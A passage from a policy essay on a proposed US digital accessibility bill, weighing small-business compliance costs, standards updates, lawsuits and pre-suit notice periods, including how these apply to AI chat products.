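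American users may benefit anyway if developers sell the same software in Europe and the United States. But these users have no right to the European version, and a company could make only that version accessible.

### The cost to small businesses

Opponents of new rules object first to the cost. The unofficial summary site congress.wiki (2026) raises compliance and litigation costs and suggests that the accessibility bill's grants of up to $10,000 may be too small. There would also be too few grants for the tens of millions of small businesses in the United States. The bill authorizes $35.15 million a year, enough for 3,515 full grants if none of the money went to the training and advice it also has to fund.

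For the bill's supporters, the duty on commercial providers is a better answer than the undue burden defense. If vendors had to sell accessible chat windows and website builders, most small shops would never need a grant. Vendors would pass on some of the cost, but they could spread the cost of each repair across thousands of customers.

Opponents also argue that detailed standards freeze design. Section 508, for example, still holds federal agencies to the 2008 version of WCAG. The bill requires an update every three years, but the DOJ's record makes that schedule doubtful. WCAG does leave designers considerable freedom, because a criterion such as keyboard access requires a result, not a particular layout. The objection is stronger for conversational AI, because nobody yet knows which tests will still make sense in five years. That favors rules on outcomes, such as a working alternative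 to speech, over rules on particular features.

### Lawsuits and time to repair

The accessibility bill would almost certainly bring more lawsuits. It would let plaintiffs recover damages as well as the legal fees that already support thousands of website suits a year, and it would cover businesses that some courts now exempt. Supporters see enforcement as the bill's purpose. The American Council of the Blind (2026) blames inaccessible digital services on "inconsistent standards and limited enforcement". According to the Office of Steny Hoyer, Representative Hoyer, who helped write the ADA, argued that equal access to all spaces "ought to include digital spaces".

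Business groups have long wanted a notice period, which would require a disabled person to report a barrier and allow time for repair before suing. In 2018, the House passed such a bill for barriers in buildings, but the Senate did not take it up. The Online Accessibility Act of 2021 would have given website owners 90 days. The accessibility bill would instead bar the DOJ and the EEOC from requiring notice. The AI Civil Rights Act would require plaintiffs to notify the FTC and their state attorney general, but would give the company no time to repair.

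The argument for requiring notice before a lawsuit is strongest under Title III, because a business that promptly removes the barrier has given the customer everything a court would order except legal fees.

The main argument against notice is that businesses would have little reason to act before someone complained. Suppose making a site accessible costs $3,000 and the chance of a complaint in any year is 2%. With a free repair period, a shop that waited for a complaint would spend an average of $600 over ten years, far less than it would spend by acting now. If each complaint also cost $14,000 in damages and fees, waiting would cost an average of $3,400. Disabled customers would lack access while the shop waited in both cases, but the shop would save money by acting early only in the second.

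A notice requirement, like the repair period in Kansas, works poorly for AI products because an update can bring a barrier back. Each return would require a new letter, so the translator could lose access repeatedly without ever gaining the right to sue.

A compromise could excuse a small business from damages for its first failure if it repaired the barrier within 30 days and then tested every release with a screen reader. If the barrier came back, the customer could sue immediately. Large developers would not need this protection, because they can afford to test before release.
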